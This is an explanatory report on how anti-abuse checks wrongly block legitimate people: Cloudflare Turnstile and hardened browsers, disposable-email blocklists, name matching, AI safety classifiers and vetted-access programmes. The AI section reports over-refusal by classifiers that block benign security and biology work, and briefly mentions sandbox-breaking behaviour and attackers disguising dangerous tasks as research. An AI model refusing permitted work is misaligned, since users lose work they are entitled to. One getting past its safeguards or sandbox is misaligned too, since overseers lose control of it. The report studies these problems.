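mstremante also pointed out that Cloudflare issues no challenges by default, and that its customers turn them on, usually because they have a bot problem. This matters to anyone who wants to complain. In a bug report about Firefox 128, dundir, in *privacy.resistFingerprint breaks Cloudflare Verification*, says that Cloudflare sends blocked users to the website's owner, who may send them back to Cloudflare. The website chose to have a check but didn't design it, while Cloudflare designed it but has no direct relationship with the person it stops.

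In August 2025 Cloudflare announced a programme for working with browser developers. It acknowledged that checks built around the most common browsers risk excluding legitimate users ("We cannot overfit to the top 5 browsers"), but said that relaxing them too far would give abusers more room. Developers of browsers that Cloudflare doesn't officially support have to sign a non-disclosure agreement to join, according to a post in Pale Moon's *CloudFlare: summary and status* thread.

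The programme didn't prevent another failure. In April 2026 Pale Moon users lost access to some sites for about a week, according to forum posts by Kand_in_Sky (2026), in *Cloudflare Verification Loop issues*, and others. They blamed Pale Moon's lack of a graphics setting that the major browsers support but that appears only in a draft of the relevant standard. When the sites began working again, Cloudflare's diagnostic page still rejected the browser. Pale Moon's founder concluded that Cloudflare had made an exception for it without fixing the underlying problem. If so, a later update could easily cause the same failure.

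### Turnstile and hardened browsers in 2026

Turnstile, Cloudflare's replacement for picture puzzles, usually checks the browser without asking the visitor to solve anything. *Cloudflare Turnstile requiring fingerprintable WebGL* (hacktivis.me, 2026) reports that in late May 2026 the check began looping endlessly in a browser that uses WebKitGTK, a Linux version of Safari's browser engine. Turnstile's test page flagged false graphics information. Cloudflare said that privacy tools that block or randomise fingerprinting "make your browser look like a bot trying to hide its identity", and suggested allowing fingerprinting temporarily.

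One failed browser does not show that Cloudflare had banned every WebKitGTK browser or that the only possible purpose was tracking, as the author concluded. Cloudflare's *Turnstile Privacy Addendum* (2025) says that the company processes the data only to protect websites by telling people from bots. Although this is the company's own assurance, the test has an obvious use besides tracking.

Strong privacy settings don't always cause a failure. Firefox 145 passed in the author's test with its fingerprinting resistance turned on. In a Privacy Guides thread with the same title, a user reported that Mullvad Browser passed with all its protections active. A commenter in a Hacker News discussion of the post got through using a VPN and a hardened Firefox with graphics acceleration turned off. That commenter suspected that Turnstile had rejected the WebKitGTK browser for its unusual fingerprint rather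 than for hiding something.

These passes fit privacy developers' long-held idea that people are safer when their browsers all look alike. Mullvad Browser gives its users a common fingerprint, which Cloudflare can learn to recognise and accept. Someone with a rare browser or a personal mix of settings shares a fingerprint with few other people.

Even a hardened version of a popular browser can fail browser checks for a while. The Firefox 128 bug report describes checks that looped endlessly whenever fingerprinting resistance was on. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, couldn't reproduce the problem on three computers, and the checks later began to pass, apparently because Cloudflare had changed something. The person who reported the bug may well have had a real problem that was rare among Firefox users.

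The most recent case involves Helium, a browser that adds slight random changes to the hidden pictures websites use for fingerprinting. Cubbins (2026) reports in *Helium browser dev recommends per-site exceptions while working to fix Cloudflare Turnstile* that these changes made Cloudflare Turnstile fail. Less than two weeks later, a Turnstile update broke verification for people using the protection, according to *Helium browser dev asks Cloudflare for help after latest Turnstile update* (Cubbins, 2026). On November 17, Cloudflare said in a status notice, *Turnstile verification failures* (2026), that it was investigating failures among users with fingerprinting protection, including Helium users.

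Turning off the protection for one website gets the user in, but it may also let that site's other scripts fingerprint the browser. Cloudflare's promise about its own use of the data doesn't cover those scripts. A user who does this no longer shows up as a false positive, but they have given up the privacy they chose the browser for.

All these reports come from people who knew enough to identify the cause and post about it, so they show that failures happen but not how often. Even a very low rate would affect many people. Cloudflare's *The most-seen UI on the Internet?* (2026) reports that the company serves 7.6 billion challenges a day. If half went to people and one in 10,000 of those wrongly failed, there would be 380,000 wrongful failures a day. Many would be repeated attempts by the same people, since someone whose browser fails on one Turnstile site will probably fail on the next.

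## Who is blocked by email bans and name matching

Many sites reject forms that give an email address from a throwaway-inbox service, which tends to block people who want to keep their real address private. Some also compare the visitor's name with a list, which blocks people who share a name with someone on it.

### From a shared list to a sign-up form

Most websites verify new users only by emailing the address they gave, so anyone who controls many inboxes can open an account with each. Castle's *Inside the infrastructure behind fake signups* describes services that let a program create inboxes and read the confirmation messages in bulk. A fraudster can use these services to claim the same free trial repeatedly or to return after a ban.

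Volunteers collect the domains of such services in public lists. A well-known one, *disposable email domains*, is a text file on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anyone can propose an addition, and the maintainers ask for a link to where people can generate an address so they can check it. They say only that "chances are they were disposable at one point in time", and don't promise that every domain on the list still is.

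The same repository offers code in eight programming languages that developers can paste into a sign-up form. The code rejects an email address if the domain after the @ sign is on the list. The Python version shows the visitor the message "Please enter your permanent email address." The Ruby version shows only "invalid email", so the visitor would probably look for a typing mistake.

Maintainers also copy entries from one another's lists. *The World's Largest Disposable Email Domain List* describes a weekly process that merges six or more lists into a single list of over 180,000 domains. A wrong entry can spread this way, and a correction to the original may not reach every copy. One older list, ivolo's *disposable-email-domains*, carries a notice that nobody maintains it, but developers can still install it.

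Lists of blocked email domains can differ greatly. WPCoreTools (2026), which makes add-ons for the website software WordPress, includes five such lists in one blocker. The two that it turns on by default have about 5,400 and 4,500 domains. Combined, they have about 9,800 different domains, so they hardly overlap. Whether someone can sign up may depend on which list the site's developer chose.

### Throwaway inboxes and forwarding aliases

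A throwaway inbox usually needs no registration, and anyone who knows the address can read it. For *Characterizing Pixel Tracking through the Lens of Disposable Email Services*, Hu, Peng and Wang opened inboxes with common usernames at seven services and collected 2.3 million messages in three months from late 2017. More than 89,000 of them concerned account registration, login codes or password resets. People had used these inboxes for PayPal accounts and applications to healthcare programmes, which a stranger could have taken over. An operator therefore has some reason to refuse a throwaway address even from an honest user.

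A forwarding alias passes messages on to the user's ordinary inbox. Privacy Guides' *Email Aliasing* explains that it is private and can be permanent. Mozilla's Firefox Relay and Apple's Hide My Email both work this way. The website can reach its customer, who can switch off the alias if the site leaks or sells it.

Aliases still let one person appear to be several, which worries operators who offer one free trial per person. How much this helps an abuser depends on the alias service's limits. Firefox Relay gives each user five free addresses, according to Mozilla's *Make protecting your inbox easier with Firefox Relay Premium*. Getting 1,000 addresses would take 200 free Relay accounts, while a throwaway service could supply them all without any registration. Paying Relay customers can create as many addresses as they need, though Mozilla limits how quickly.

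### The 2022 dispute over Firefox Relay

In November 2021, Luke Crouch, a privacy engineer at Mozilla, asked the maintainer of the burner-email-providers list to remove mozmail.com, the domain Firefox Relay uses for its aliases. Crouch cited the limits on how many aliases people could create, and the domain was soon removed. *Firefox Relay's Addition to Disposable Email Blocklist Upsets Users*, a republished BleepingComputer article, describes what happened when the maintainers of another blocklist, disposable-email-domains, considered the same question two months later.

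A co-maintainer of a disposable email blocklist had suggested adding relay.firefox.com. Dustin Ingram, a co-maintainer who also worked on Google's open-source security team, argued that a Relay address was "never going to be a primary email" and would always forward somewhere else. Users replied that Relay protected them from spam and data leaks. One said it was a poor tool for sending spam because they could only use it to answer messages, not start a conversation. The maintainers locked the discussion, which Vumetric's *Firefox Relay gets added to disposable email blocklist, angers users* (2022) covered on January 17.

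Neither argument settled the matter. Ingram was right that Relay addresses forward messages, but an operator mostly needs to know whether messages arrive and how many addresses one person can get. The point about sending spam didn't resolve the worry about repeated sign-ups.

The proposed entry, relay.firefox.com, would also have had little effect, because that domain belongs to the service's website and mozmail.com was not on the list at the time. The entry broke the repository's automated tests, as the contributor Martin Cech complained, apparently because the list accepts only domains without a prefix such as "relay". BleepingComputer reported that the maintainers had decided to add Relay, while TechRadar's *Firefox Relay may not be as useful as you thought* described the addition as a co-maintainer's suggestion.

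Fastmail, a paid email provider, avoided this problem because its masked addresses can end in fastmail.com, like its ordinary addresses, and the maintainers had put that domain on their allowlist. Someone using a masked Fastmail address could therefore be accepted where a Relay user might be blocked, although both are hiding their real address.

### Privacy services on today's lists

List makers disagree about whether to block forwarding aliases. Castle leaves privacy services such as SimpleLogin and Addy off its list of 1,000 domains, and says public lists that include them cause unnecessary false positives. WPCoreTools can block Relay, Hide My Email and Proton Mail, but leaves that option off by default because "plenty of legitimate paying customers" prefer such services. People had downloaded its blocker only 116 times by late May 2026, so it serves as an illustration.

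Some email checkers are stricter. A library for checking email addresses added some Proton and Mozilla domains in November 2024, according to a changelog on Yarn, a directory of software packages. In May 2026, Check-Mail's *manumonti.mozmail.com is a disposable email domain* gave a Relay subdomain a risk score of 100 out of 100 based on an automated analysis. Mozilla gives these subdomains to individual paying subscribers, so the score probably applied to one customer.

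Users' reports are hard to interpret. In the forum thread *Services blocking aliases*, some people say the note-taking app Notesnook refused their SimpleLogin aliases, while others say it accepted them, possibly because they used different SimpleLogin domains. Mozilla's help pages have an entry on why a site won't accept a Relay address, so refusals are at least common enough to prompt questions.

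There seems to be no public measurement of how many legitimate users these bans turn away. Mozilla's *Firefox Relay* page showed about 243,600 users of the Firefox extension in 2026. Any of them might meet a ban, but the page doesn't show how many did. An operator could measure its own false positives fairly easily. For example, it could run WPCoreTools for a month in the mode that records matches without rejecting anybody, then check how many of the matched accounts had caused trouble.

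### What large platforms refuse

In *One Email, Many Faces*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested the sign-up forms of 18 popular platforms, providing the best evidence of what sites refuse. They focused mainly on plus-addressing, where a provider delivers mail for alice+work@example.com to alice@example.com. Krebs on Security (2022) recommended the technique for tracing leaks and fighting spam, but warned that some websites don't allow it and that it can complicate account recovery.

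Abusers also use email aliases. Wu and colleagues found that somebody had used one address to open as many as 139 accounts on npm, a site for sharing JavaScript code, and published 3,904 packages there to manipulate search results. Nine of the 18 platforms could not detect this kind of alias from any provider. Cloudflare, by contrast, refused every address containing a plus sign, even from providers where the plus sign doesn't create an alias.

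Some platforms refused entire email providers. Vimeo rejected addresses at qq.com and sina.com, and X would not deliver confirmation emails to sina.com, sohu.com, aliyun.com or 2925.com. All of these are Chinese services, and several are mainstream. Wu and colleagues don't establish why the platforms refused them or how many people were affected. Heavy spam from those domains is a likely reason, but a Chinese user whose only inbox is at qq.com isn't using a throwaway address.

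A platform can often limit aliases without banning them. Wu and colleagues released OriginMail, a tool that converts an alias to the address behind it. A site that uses it can accept alice+work@gmail.com and still detect that Alice already has an account. The tool has to follow each provider's rules. Proton Mail ignores hyphens in usernames but Gmail doesn't, so a site that stripped hyphens from every address would treat some different Gmail users as one person.

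This doesn't work for Relay, because its random addresses contain no clue to the real one. In *Throwaway email blocklists want to block Firefox Relay*, Sisk, who founded a competing alias service, suggests that the website ask the alias service whether the person behind a new address has registered there before. The service would answer only yes or no, so the site would never learn the person's other addresses. Sisk also wants the website to identify itself only by a secret code, so that the alias service can't tell which site is asking. The service could probably still guess the site from the welcome message it forwards a minute later. The scheme would stop someone from claiming two trials with aliases from the same service, but not if they used a different service for each.

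The owner of a wrongly listed domain can ask for its removal. The maintainers of disposable-email-domains accept removal requests on GitHub that give reasons. So do the maintainers of a much larger list, also called *disposable email domains*, which publishes a map of which source added each entry. This helps email companies, but a customer who sees "invalid email" is unlikely to know that a list exists.

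### When two people have the same name

A name check compares a person's name with a list of people the operator wants to keep out, such as those under sanctions, or to protect, such as celebrities. Stricter versions also require the birth date to match, but people with common names can share both their name and birth date with someone else.

Take 1,000 people with the same name, born evenly over 60 years, or about 21,915 days. There are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 ways to pair them, and each pair has a 1 in 21,915 chance of sharing a birth date:

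499,500 / 21,915 ≈ 23 pairs

About 45 of the 1,000 people would have a namesake born on the same day, which makes about 23 pairs. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of people, so 2,000 people would produce about 91 pairs and ten people would almost never produce one. Nearly all false matches therefore affect people with common names.

That calculation applies when an operator compares every record with every other, for instance to find duplicates. A check against a short list does less damage if it uses the birth date. If one of the 1,000 people is on a sanctions list, a check on the name alone flags the other 999. Adding the year of birth reduces that to about 17. With the full date, the chance of flagging anyone innocent is about 1 in 22.

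### A sanctions list and a voter roll

One of the best-documented cases of name matching blocking an innocent person predates AI-driven abuse. In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California, and the dealer ordered a credit report from TransUnion. The report carried an alert that his name matched one on the US Treasury's sanctions list, which includes terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. The dealer refused to sell to him, and his wife bought the car instead.

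Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to businesses could seek damages over the inaccurate alerts. The majority held that the others had suffered no concrete harm from alerts that nobody had seen. The case shows that a crude name check can mislabel thousands of people, but it doesn't give an error rate, because the class covered only certain people who received mailings from TransUnion over about seven months.

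*One Person, One Vote* (Sharad Goel and colleagues, 2020) estimated that about one in 4,000 voters cast two ballots in the 2012 American presidential election. The true rate may be lower, because poll workers sometimes record a vote against the wrong person. The paper also examined a proposal to cancel the older of two voter registrations that shared a name and birth date. In states where Social Security data helped identify people, it found that this could impede about 300 legitimate votes for every double vote prevented.

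By the rule for weighing harms, the proposal makes sense only if one double vote is worse than 300 lost votes. Some of the 300 would be lost even if officials identified every voter correctly, because a person registered in two states might vote only once, under the older registration, and still lose that vote.

### The other Mark Zuckerberg

Mark S. Zuckerberg is a bankruptcy lawyer in Indiana. His lawsuit accuses Meta, the company that Mark E. Zuckerberg runs, of disabling his Facebook accounts nine times in eight years, according to *An Indiana lawyer named Mark Zuckerberg is suing Meta* (Rogelberg, 2025). Meta's stated reasons included "impersonating a celebrity". The lawyer says he had to send images of his driving licence and credit card and a video of his face each time. Getting an account back sometimes took four to six months. He had spent $11,000 on advertising his firm.

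Meta restored the lawyer Mark Zuckerberg's account and said it had disabled it in error and was working to prevent a repeat (Bhaskar, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg takes Mark Zuckerberg to court over Facebook bans*). It is unclear whether software matched his name or other users reported the account, and nothing suggests that the problem began with AI. People make the same mistake without software. In 2020 the state of Washington sued him, believing he was Meta's chief executive.

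This case is extreme because the name is so famous, but the repetition is the most worrying part. After first checking his licence, Meta had good evidence that the lawyer was using his real name, yet he says it disabled his pages eight more times.

### Which names collide most

People are most likely to share a name where a few surnames cover much of the population. About a fifth of South Koreans are called Kim, while less than 1% of Americans are called Smith, the most common surname in the United States. The chance that two randomly chosen South Koreans are both called Kim is about 4%, compared with less than 0.01% for two Americans both called Smith. Nguyen is similarly common in Vietnam. Given names distinguish many of these people, but less well when a form leaves out middle names or accents.

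Many Chinese names with different characters and tones are spelled the same way in the Latin alphabet. A single Arabic name often has several Latin spellings, such as Mohammed and Muhammad, so an operator who wants to catch a listed person under any of them has to accept near matches, which also catch more people who aren't on the list.

Placeholder birth dates make coincidental matches more common. Officials often record January 1 for refugees and others whose birth date is unknown. If 100 of the 1,000 people in the earlier example had that date, with birth years spread over the same 60 years, those 100 alone would produce about 82 matching pairs, compared with 23 for all 1,000 people in the original example.

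A common name causes false matches only if someone on the list has it. American sanctions lists include many people from Latin America and the Middle East, so people with Spanish and Arabic names probably get a disproportionate share of false matches in the United States. There seems to be no public comparison of false-match rates between cultures for the checks that websites and employers use.

### Impostors and fake applicants

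AI gives operators more reason to check names. A model can write a plausible profile in a celebrity's name or help someone imitate another person's face in a video interview. Gartner, a research company, predicted in 2025 that a quarter of job candidates' profiles worldwide would be fake by 2028. Employers who fear fake applicants may check names against credit files, public records and sanctions lists. Colleges have already added identity checks to catch ghost students, who enrol under fake or stolen identities. How much name matching has grown as a result is unknown.

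A match between an applicant's details and the records is weak evidence against this kind of fraud, because someone using a stolen identity can supply the victim's real name and birth date. If the employer later discovers the fraud and adds those details to a shared list, the victim may be blocked next.

### Adding more fields

An operator can prevent most false matches by comparing more than names. TransUnion could have used birth dates where the sanctions list gave them, and an address or part of a national identity number can distinguish people who share both a name and a birth date. However, the operator must store each extra field and could leak it. People with incomplete records benefit less, especially if the software treats a blank field as a match.

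When two people are still hard to tell apart, the operator can record the result of its first investigation. American airlines collect travellers' birth dates and gender as well as names for security screening, and a traveller who is wrongly matched can apply for a redress number to use on later bookings. A platform could mark the account as verified instead of issuing a number, so that the same name doesn't trigger another suspension.

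## How AI companies' own safeguards affect legitimate users

A security tester might ask an AI model to find a faulty permission check and prove that someone could exploit it. That request describes an attack, but the security company Escape points out that defenders run the same test to fix the flaw before attackers use it. AI companies therefore have to judge a user's purpose from a request that may look identical whether it comes from an attacker or a defender. They use automated filters to stop risky requests and ban accounts that break their rules, but they relax the filters for customers they have vetted.

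### One model with two levels of safeguards

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow the company to offer Fable to everyone, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos.

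Fable's safeguards rely on classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for restricted tasks and harmful answers. When a classifier detects one, a weaker model answers instead. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocks penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses), writing code that exploits a flaw, and most biology research. Claude Opus 4.8 handles the security requests, and Claude Opus 5 handles the biology ones.

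According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, users learn that they have been switched to an Opus model. They are therefore better informed than most people blocked by a website, and in many cases they still get an answer. But the Opus models have their own security safeguards and may refuse too.

Test scores give some idea of how much the safeguards reduce a model's usefulness. Because Fable and Mythos are the same model, a gap between their scores on harmless tasks should come from the safeguards or from chance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 55.8% for the previous Fable, the general version, and 60.9% for the previous Mythos, so Fable completed about 8% fewer tasks. On a test of scientific computing tasks, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 74.6% for the new Fable and 75.3% for the new Mythos,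 a gap small enough to be chance. Most programmers and scientists probably lose little, but a biologist studying viruses could lose nearly all the benefit of the new model.

### Harmless work that Fable blocks on purpose

Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if it did not intend the classifier to stop that request. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) divides biology requests into four bands: clearly harmful, dual-use (useful for both good and harm), very likely benign, and clearly benign. Anthropic deliberately blocks the first two on Fable, along with some of the third as a safety margin. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology requests.

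Much legitimate work is dual-use. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the developers of the blood-pressure drug captopril isolated toxic parts of snake venom. As with United Airlines' block on booking assistants, whether stopping these scientists is a false positive depends on the block's purpose. It is one if the purpose is to prevent weapons-making, but not if the purpose is to keep dual-use biology from anyone the company hasn't vetted. Anthropic could therefore eliminate false positives by its own definition and still block every vaccine researcher.

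### How often Fable blocks harmless requests

Anthropic has announced several large improvements since the launch of Fable 5, but it measured them in different ways.

| Version | Figure | What Anthropic counted |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, November 2026 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 | All blocks in early testing across three products |
| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | About 60% fewer security interventions than Fable 5 | Interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool |
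| Fable 5 update, August 2026 | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks than before | Switches to a weaker model across its products |
| Fable 5 launch, June 2026 | Under 5% of sessions affected | Sessions in which a safeguard triggered |

None of these figures is a false-positive rate. A count of blocks includes blocks on people the company meant to stop, and a percentage fall doesn't show how many blocks remain. The 55% figure combines a fall of about 60% in security blocks with a fall of about 40% in biology blocks. If those were the only two kinds, security made up about three-quarters of the blocks before the update and two-thirds after it.

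The number of blocked requests can also fall because a company changes its rules. Safeguards intervened less often on Fable 5.1 partly because Anthropic began to let people use it to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. This helps defenders as much as a more accurate classifier would, but it doesn't show that the classifier makes fewer mistakes. In its system card for Fable 5.1, which describes the model's safety testing, Anthropic says that the classifiers still block some benign uses and are more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

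At the June launch, Anthropic said it had set the safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The Register asked for a figure on refusals and got no immediate answer. Its article *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* concluded that the false-positive rate could be above or below 5% of sessions.

The false-positive rate per session is probably close to the share of sessions in which safeguards trigger, because few users are likely to be malicious. Suppose safeguards trigger in 40 of every 1,000 sessions, and one of the 1,000 involves real misuse. Even if the classifier catches that one, the other 39 flagged sessions belong to innocent people, a false-positive rate of 3.9%. The Register estimated that Anthropic had 18 million to 30 million users, so even a low rate would affect many people.

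The average also hides large differences between subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that, in independent tests soon after Fable 5's launch, the safeguards reduced its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93% to 56%. If the testers marked blocked questions as wrong, and Fable would have done as well on those as on the rest, the safeguards blocked about 40% of the questions. A chemistry or biology student would have been blocked much more often than the average user.

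On another test, Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks the safeguards sent to it, though those tasks may also have been harder. The combined pass rate was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks.

These results describe Fable 5 before the August update, and the current version should do considerably better on basic science. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* warns that outside tests go out of date quickly because a company can adjust a classifier on its servers without changing the model.

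### Why the companies accept these errors

Anthropic accepts that its safeguards block some legitimate users mainly because a single missed abuser could do great harm. Its tests suggested that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they couldn't find elsewhere. Under the rule for weighing harms, a potential catastrophe can justify blocking people who are very probably innocent. The company also says that skilled attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, so a classifier that allowed every request with a plausible explanation would miss them.

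Anthropic says that waiting for better classifiers would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. The commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* makes the same case from a user's point of view, arguing that without the safeguards, users would in practice have had to use the weaker Opus model for everything, rather than getting Mythos. This is a strong argument for someone who meets a block in one session out of 20. A virologist gains little, because they get Opus for most work either way, but is no worse off than before the launch.

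Security teams can end up worse off, because a defender who keeps the old model falls behind if attackers get better tools from somewhere else. The benefits of access can be large. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos. Those organisations found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Forrester argues that the need for approval and the high price have widened the gap between the haves and have-nots in security.

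Anthropic has narrowed that gap in some ways. Anyone can use its general models to find flaws in their own source code, and enterprise customers can have Mythos scan their code through Claude Security without full vetting. But a defender often needs to show that a flaw is exploitable before anyone will fix it, and Fable won't write the exploit.

Biologists have had to wait longer for usable access. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* also acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

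*Know Your Scientist* (2026) argues that content filtering works poorly for biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new protein or gene sequence will do. A filter that compares sequences with known dangers may therefore miss new threats, while one that blocks whole subjects stops legitimate research. The paper proposes borrowing from banks, which verify their customers' identities and watch for suspicious behaviour. Research institutions would vouch for their own scientists, and AI companies would still do some screening of the tools' output.

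### Access for vetted users

Anthropic already checks customers in this way for security work. On October 6, 2026, it reorganised its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers. The rules for each tier are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Malware analysis, incident response, checking that a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
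| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Testing power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers | Organisations, vetted with the US government | None |

According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the program is needed because the safeguards on the company's general models "block most cyber work". Joining is therefore the normal way for many professionals to do their work.

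Members give up some privacy. A personhood credential would hide its holder's identity, but an individual applying to Anthropic needs a government photo ID, must describe their work and may have to take a live selfie. The company also keeps members' data by default to monitor for misuse. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes this as accepting closer surveillance in exchange for access. Anthropic warns members that they may still meet blocks on permitted work.

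OpenAI has a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Escape, which has joined both this programme and Anthropic's, says they exist because useful security research is dual-use. A firm that works with both companies' models has to get approval from each company separately. In the life sciences, OpenAI offers special access only to select institutions that have service agreements with it, which excludes scientists working alone. It also considers the institutions' biosafety and security controls. Anthropic has a Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government.

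### Who can't get approval

Independent researchers with a paid plan can join Anthropic's Defense tier, but even those with a strong record can't join the Red Team tier, because it accepts only organisations. To join, a freelance penetration tester would have to register a business and then meet the requirements for a firm.

Those requirements favour established companies. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation, membership of certain security bodies or recent credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm that has none of these must have a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive-security certificates and recent evidence of client work. An honest new two-person firm may still fail to qualify, and without the better model it may find it harder to win the client work it needs as evidence.

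A firm approved to use Mythos needs separate approval for each client service that uses it, and Anthropic isn't yet accepting applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves. A consultant may therefore be able to test their own network with Mythos but not a client's.

Students can apply individually if they pay for a plan and already do security research, or a university can apply as an organisation. But beginners have little security work to describe, and the free plan isn't eligible. Fable will still help with secure coding, but not with practising exploits, which is part of how people train for security jobs.

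An applicant's location can affect their access as much as their work does. In April 2026, Anthropic gave access to the first Mythos model only to Glasswing's launch partners and just over 40 other organisations, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. US export controls then made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time, and Anthropic restored it for a set of American organisations after the government agreed. Mythos 5.1 was also open only to American organisations when it came out in September.

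The October expansion relaxed this, but an applicant's country still counts. An earlier version of the rules, also titled *Cyber Verification Program*, says Anthropic considers local law and the risks that someone will divert the technology or that a government could compel access. It also says the company is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are understandable, but an honest security team can't resolve those about its country's laws by providing evidence about itself.

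Like voluntary proofs of personhood, verification can also make things harder for unverified users, because abusers make up a larger share of them once many legitimate users have verified. The company then has more reason to keep Fable strict, and fewer professional customers to complain. The innocent users still asking Fable for help with exploits would include many students, freelancers and small firms that couldn't qualify for verification.

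### Banned accounts

A ban does more harm than a blocked request because the user loses the whole service, even for work unrelated to security or biology. Measures against distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, can also affect honest developers. Anthropic says that rivals often use thousands of fake accounts for distillation. With Fable 5.1, the company began restricting how new developer accounts can edit earlier parts of a conversation. It expects this rule to disrupt a small number of customers' software once it applies to everyone.

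Fake accounts make ban figures hard to interpret. Suppose a company bans 100,000 accounts and restores 200 of them on appeal, or 0.2%. If 95,000 of the banned accounts were fakes made by a few abusers, the 200 are 4% of the 5,000 that belonged to separate people.

Neither percentage is the share of bans that were wrong. Some innocent people never appeal, perhaps because they can open another account or don't expect anyone to listen, and reviewers may wrongly reject appeals from others. Some of the restored accounts may also have broken the rules. A low reversal rate could therefore mean that the company bans accurately or that it is reluctant to reverse its bans. The company could find out by having staff who don't know the original decision recheck a random sample of bans, including ones that nobody appealed.

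## Whether stricter defences stop abusers who adapt

The earlier examples assumed that abusers don't react to a filter, but they can often tell when it starts blocking them and change their behaviour until they get past it. Most innocent users don't know what the filter measures and go on as before. If abusers adapt and innocent users don't, a stricter rule raises the false-positive rate permanently but lowers the false-negative rate only until the abusers have adapted.

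Adapting takes money and effort, though, so a stricter rule can still work if it makes abuse unprofitable. But honest people may have to spend more money and effort too.

### Paying to look acceptable

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, model an institution that publishes a rule for accepting people. Anyone can change the traits the rule looks at, but only at a cost, and they do so only if acceptance is worth the expense. The social burden is the average cost that people who deserve acceptance would have to pay to get it:

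social burden = E[ min *c*(*x*, *x*′) | innocent ]

Here *x* stands for a person's current traits, *x*′ for any traits the rule accepts, and *c* for the cost of changing from one to the other.

Suppose a website scores visitors from 0 to 100 on how ordinary they look. Abusers score 30. Four-fifths of honest users score 80, and the rest, who have old devices or privacy tools, score 50. Raising a score by ten points costs $1, and access is worth $3 to everyone. A threshold of 40 would block all the abusers and no honest users if nobody adapted, but an abuser will pay $1 to reach it. The site therefore raises the threshold to 65. Reaching that would cost an abuser $3.50, so the abusers give up. Honest users who start at 50 must now spend $1.50 each, an average of 30 cents across all honest users. They still get in, so the false-positive rate is zero and doesn't reflect this harm.

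Milli and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In their model, if an institution ignores adaptation when it sets its threshold, any change to that threshold that makes its decisions more accurate also increases the social burden. The burden is heavier for groups whose honest members start with lower scores or find it harder to change them. In a dataset of 301,536 American credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did, so a stricter lender would impose more of the extra burden on Black borrowers.

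The model also supports strictness up to a point, because the stricter site keeps out more abusers. But it assumes that abusers and honest people pay the same price for the same change. Automation can make changes cheaper for abusers, and whether strictness works depends largely on who can adapt more cheaply. If software halves what abusers pay in the example, they can afford to meet any threshold up to 90. A threshold of 95 would stop them, but most honest users would then have to spend $1.50, and those who start at 50 would need $4.50, which is more than access is worth. The social burden would rise from 30 cents to $2.10, and a fifth of honest users would give up.

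### Making every browser do sums

Anubis, which some archives and software projects use against scrapers, tries to make visiting a site take more computation. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a string of characters that looks random. The server sends the browser a piece of text, and the browser adds different numbers to it until the hash starts with enough zeros. The server can check the answer by computing a single hash. The browser then gets a token that usually lasts a week, as the tool's creator, Xe Iaso, explains in *Block AI scrapers with Anubis*.

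Ormandy, in *Anubis*, argues that this costs scrapers almost nothing. At the default setting he found, the hash has to start with four zeros. Each character has 16 possible values, so that takes about 16⁴, or 2¹⁶, attempts. He took Anubis's 11,508 stars on GitHub as a stand-in for the number of sites using it, and measured about 2²¹ hashes a second on a small machine that Google offers free:

11,508 × 2¹⁶ / 2²¹ ≈ 360 seconds

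Six minutes of computing would therefore be enough for a week's access to every site. An operator could require more zeros, but each one multiplies the work by 16 for both scrapers and visitors. The table extends Ormandy's calculation and adds a hypothetical device ten times slower than his machine.

| Zeros required | Scraper, all 11,508 sites | Visitor, one site | Visitor with a slow device |
|---|---|---|---|
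| 4 | 6 minutes | 0.03 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| 5 | 1.6 hours | 0.5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 26 hours | 8 seconds | 80 seconds |
| 7 | 17 days | 2 minutes | 21 minutes |

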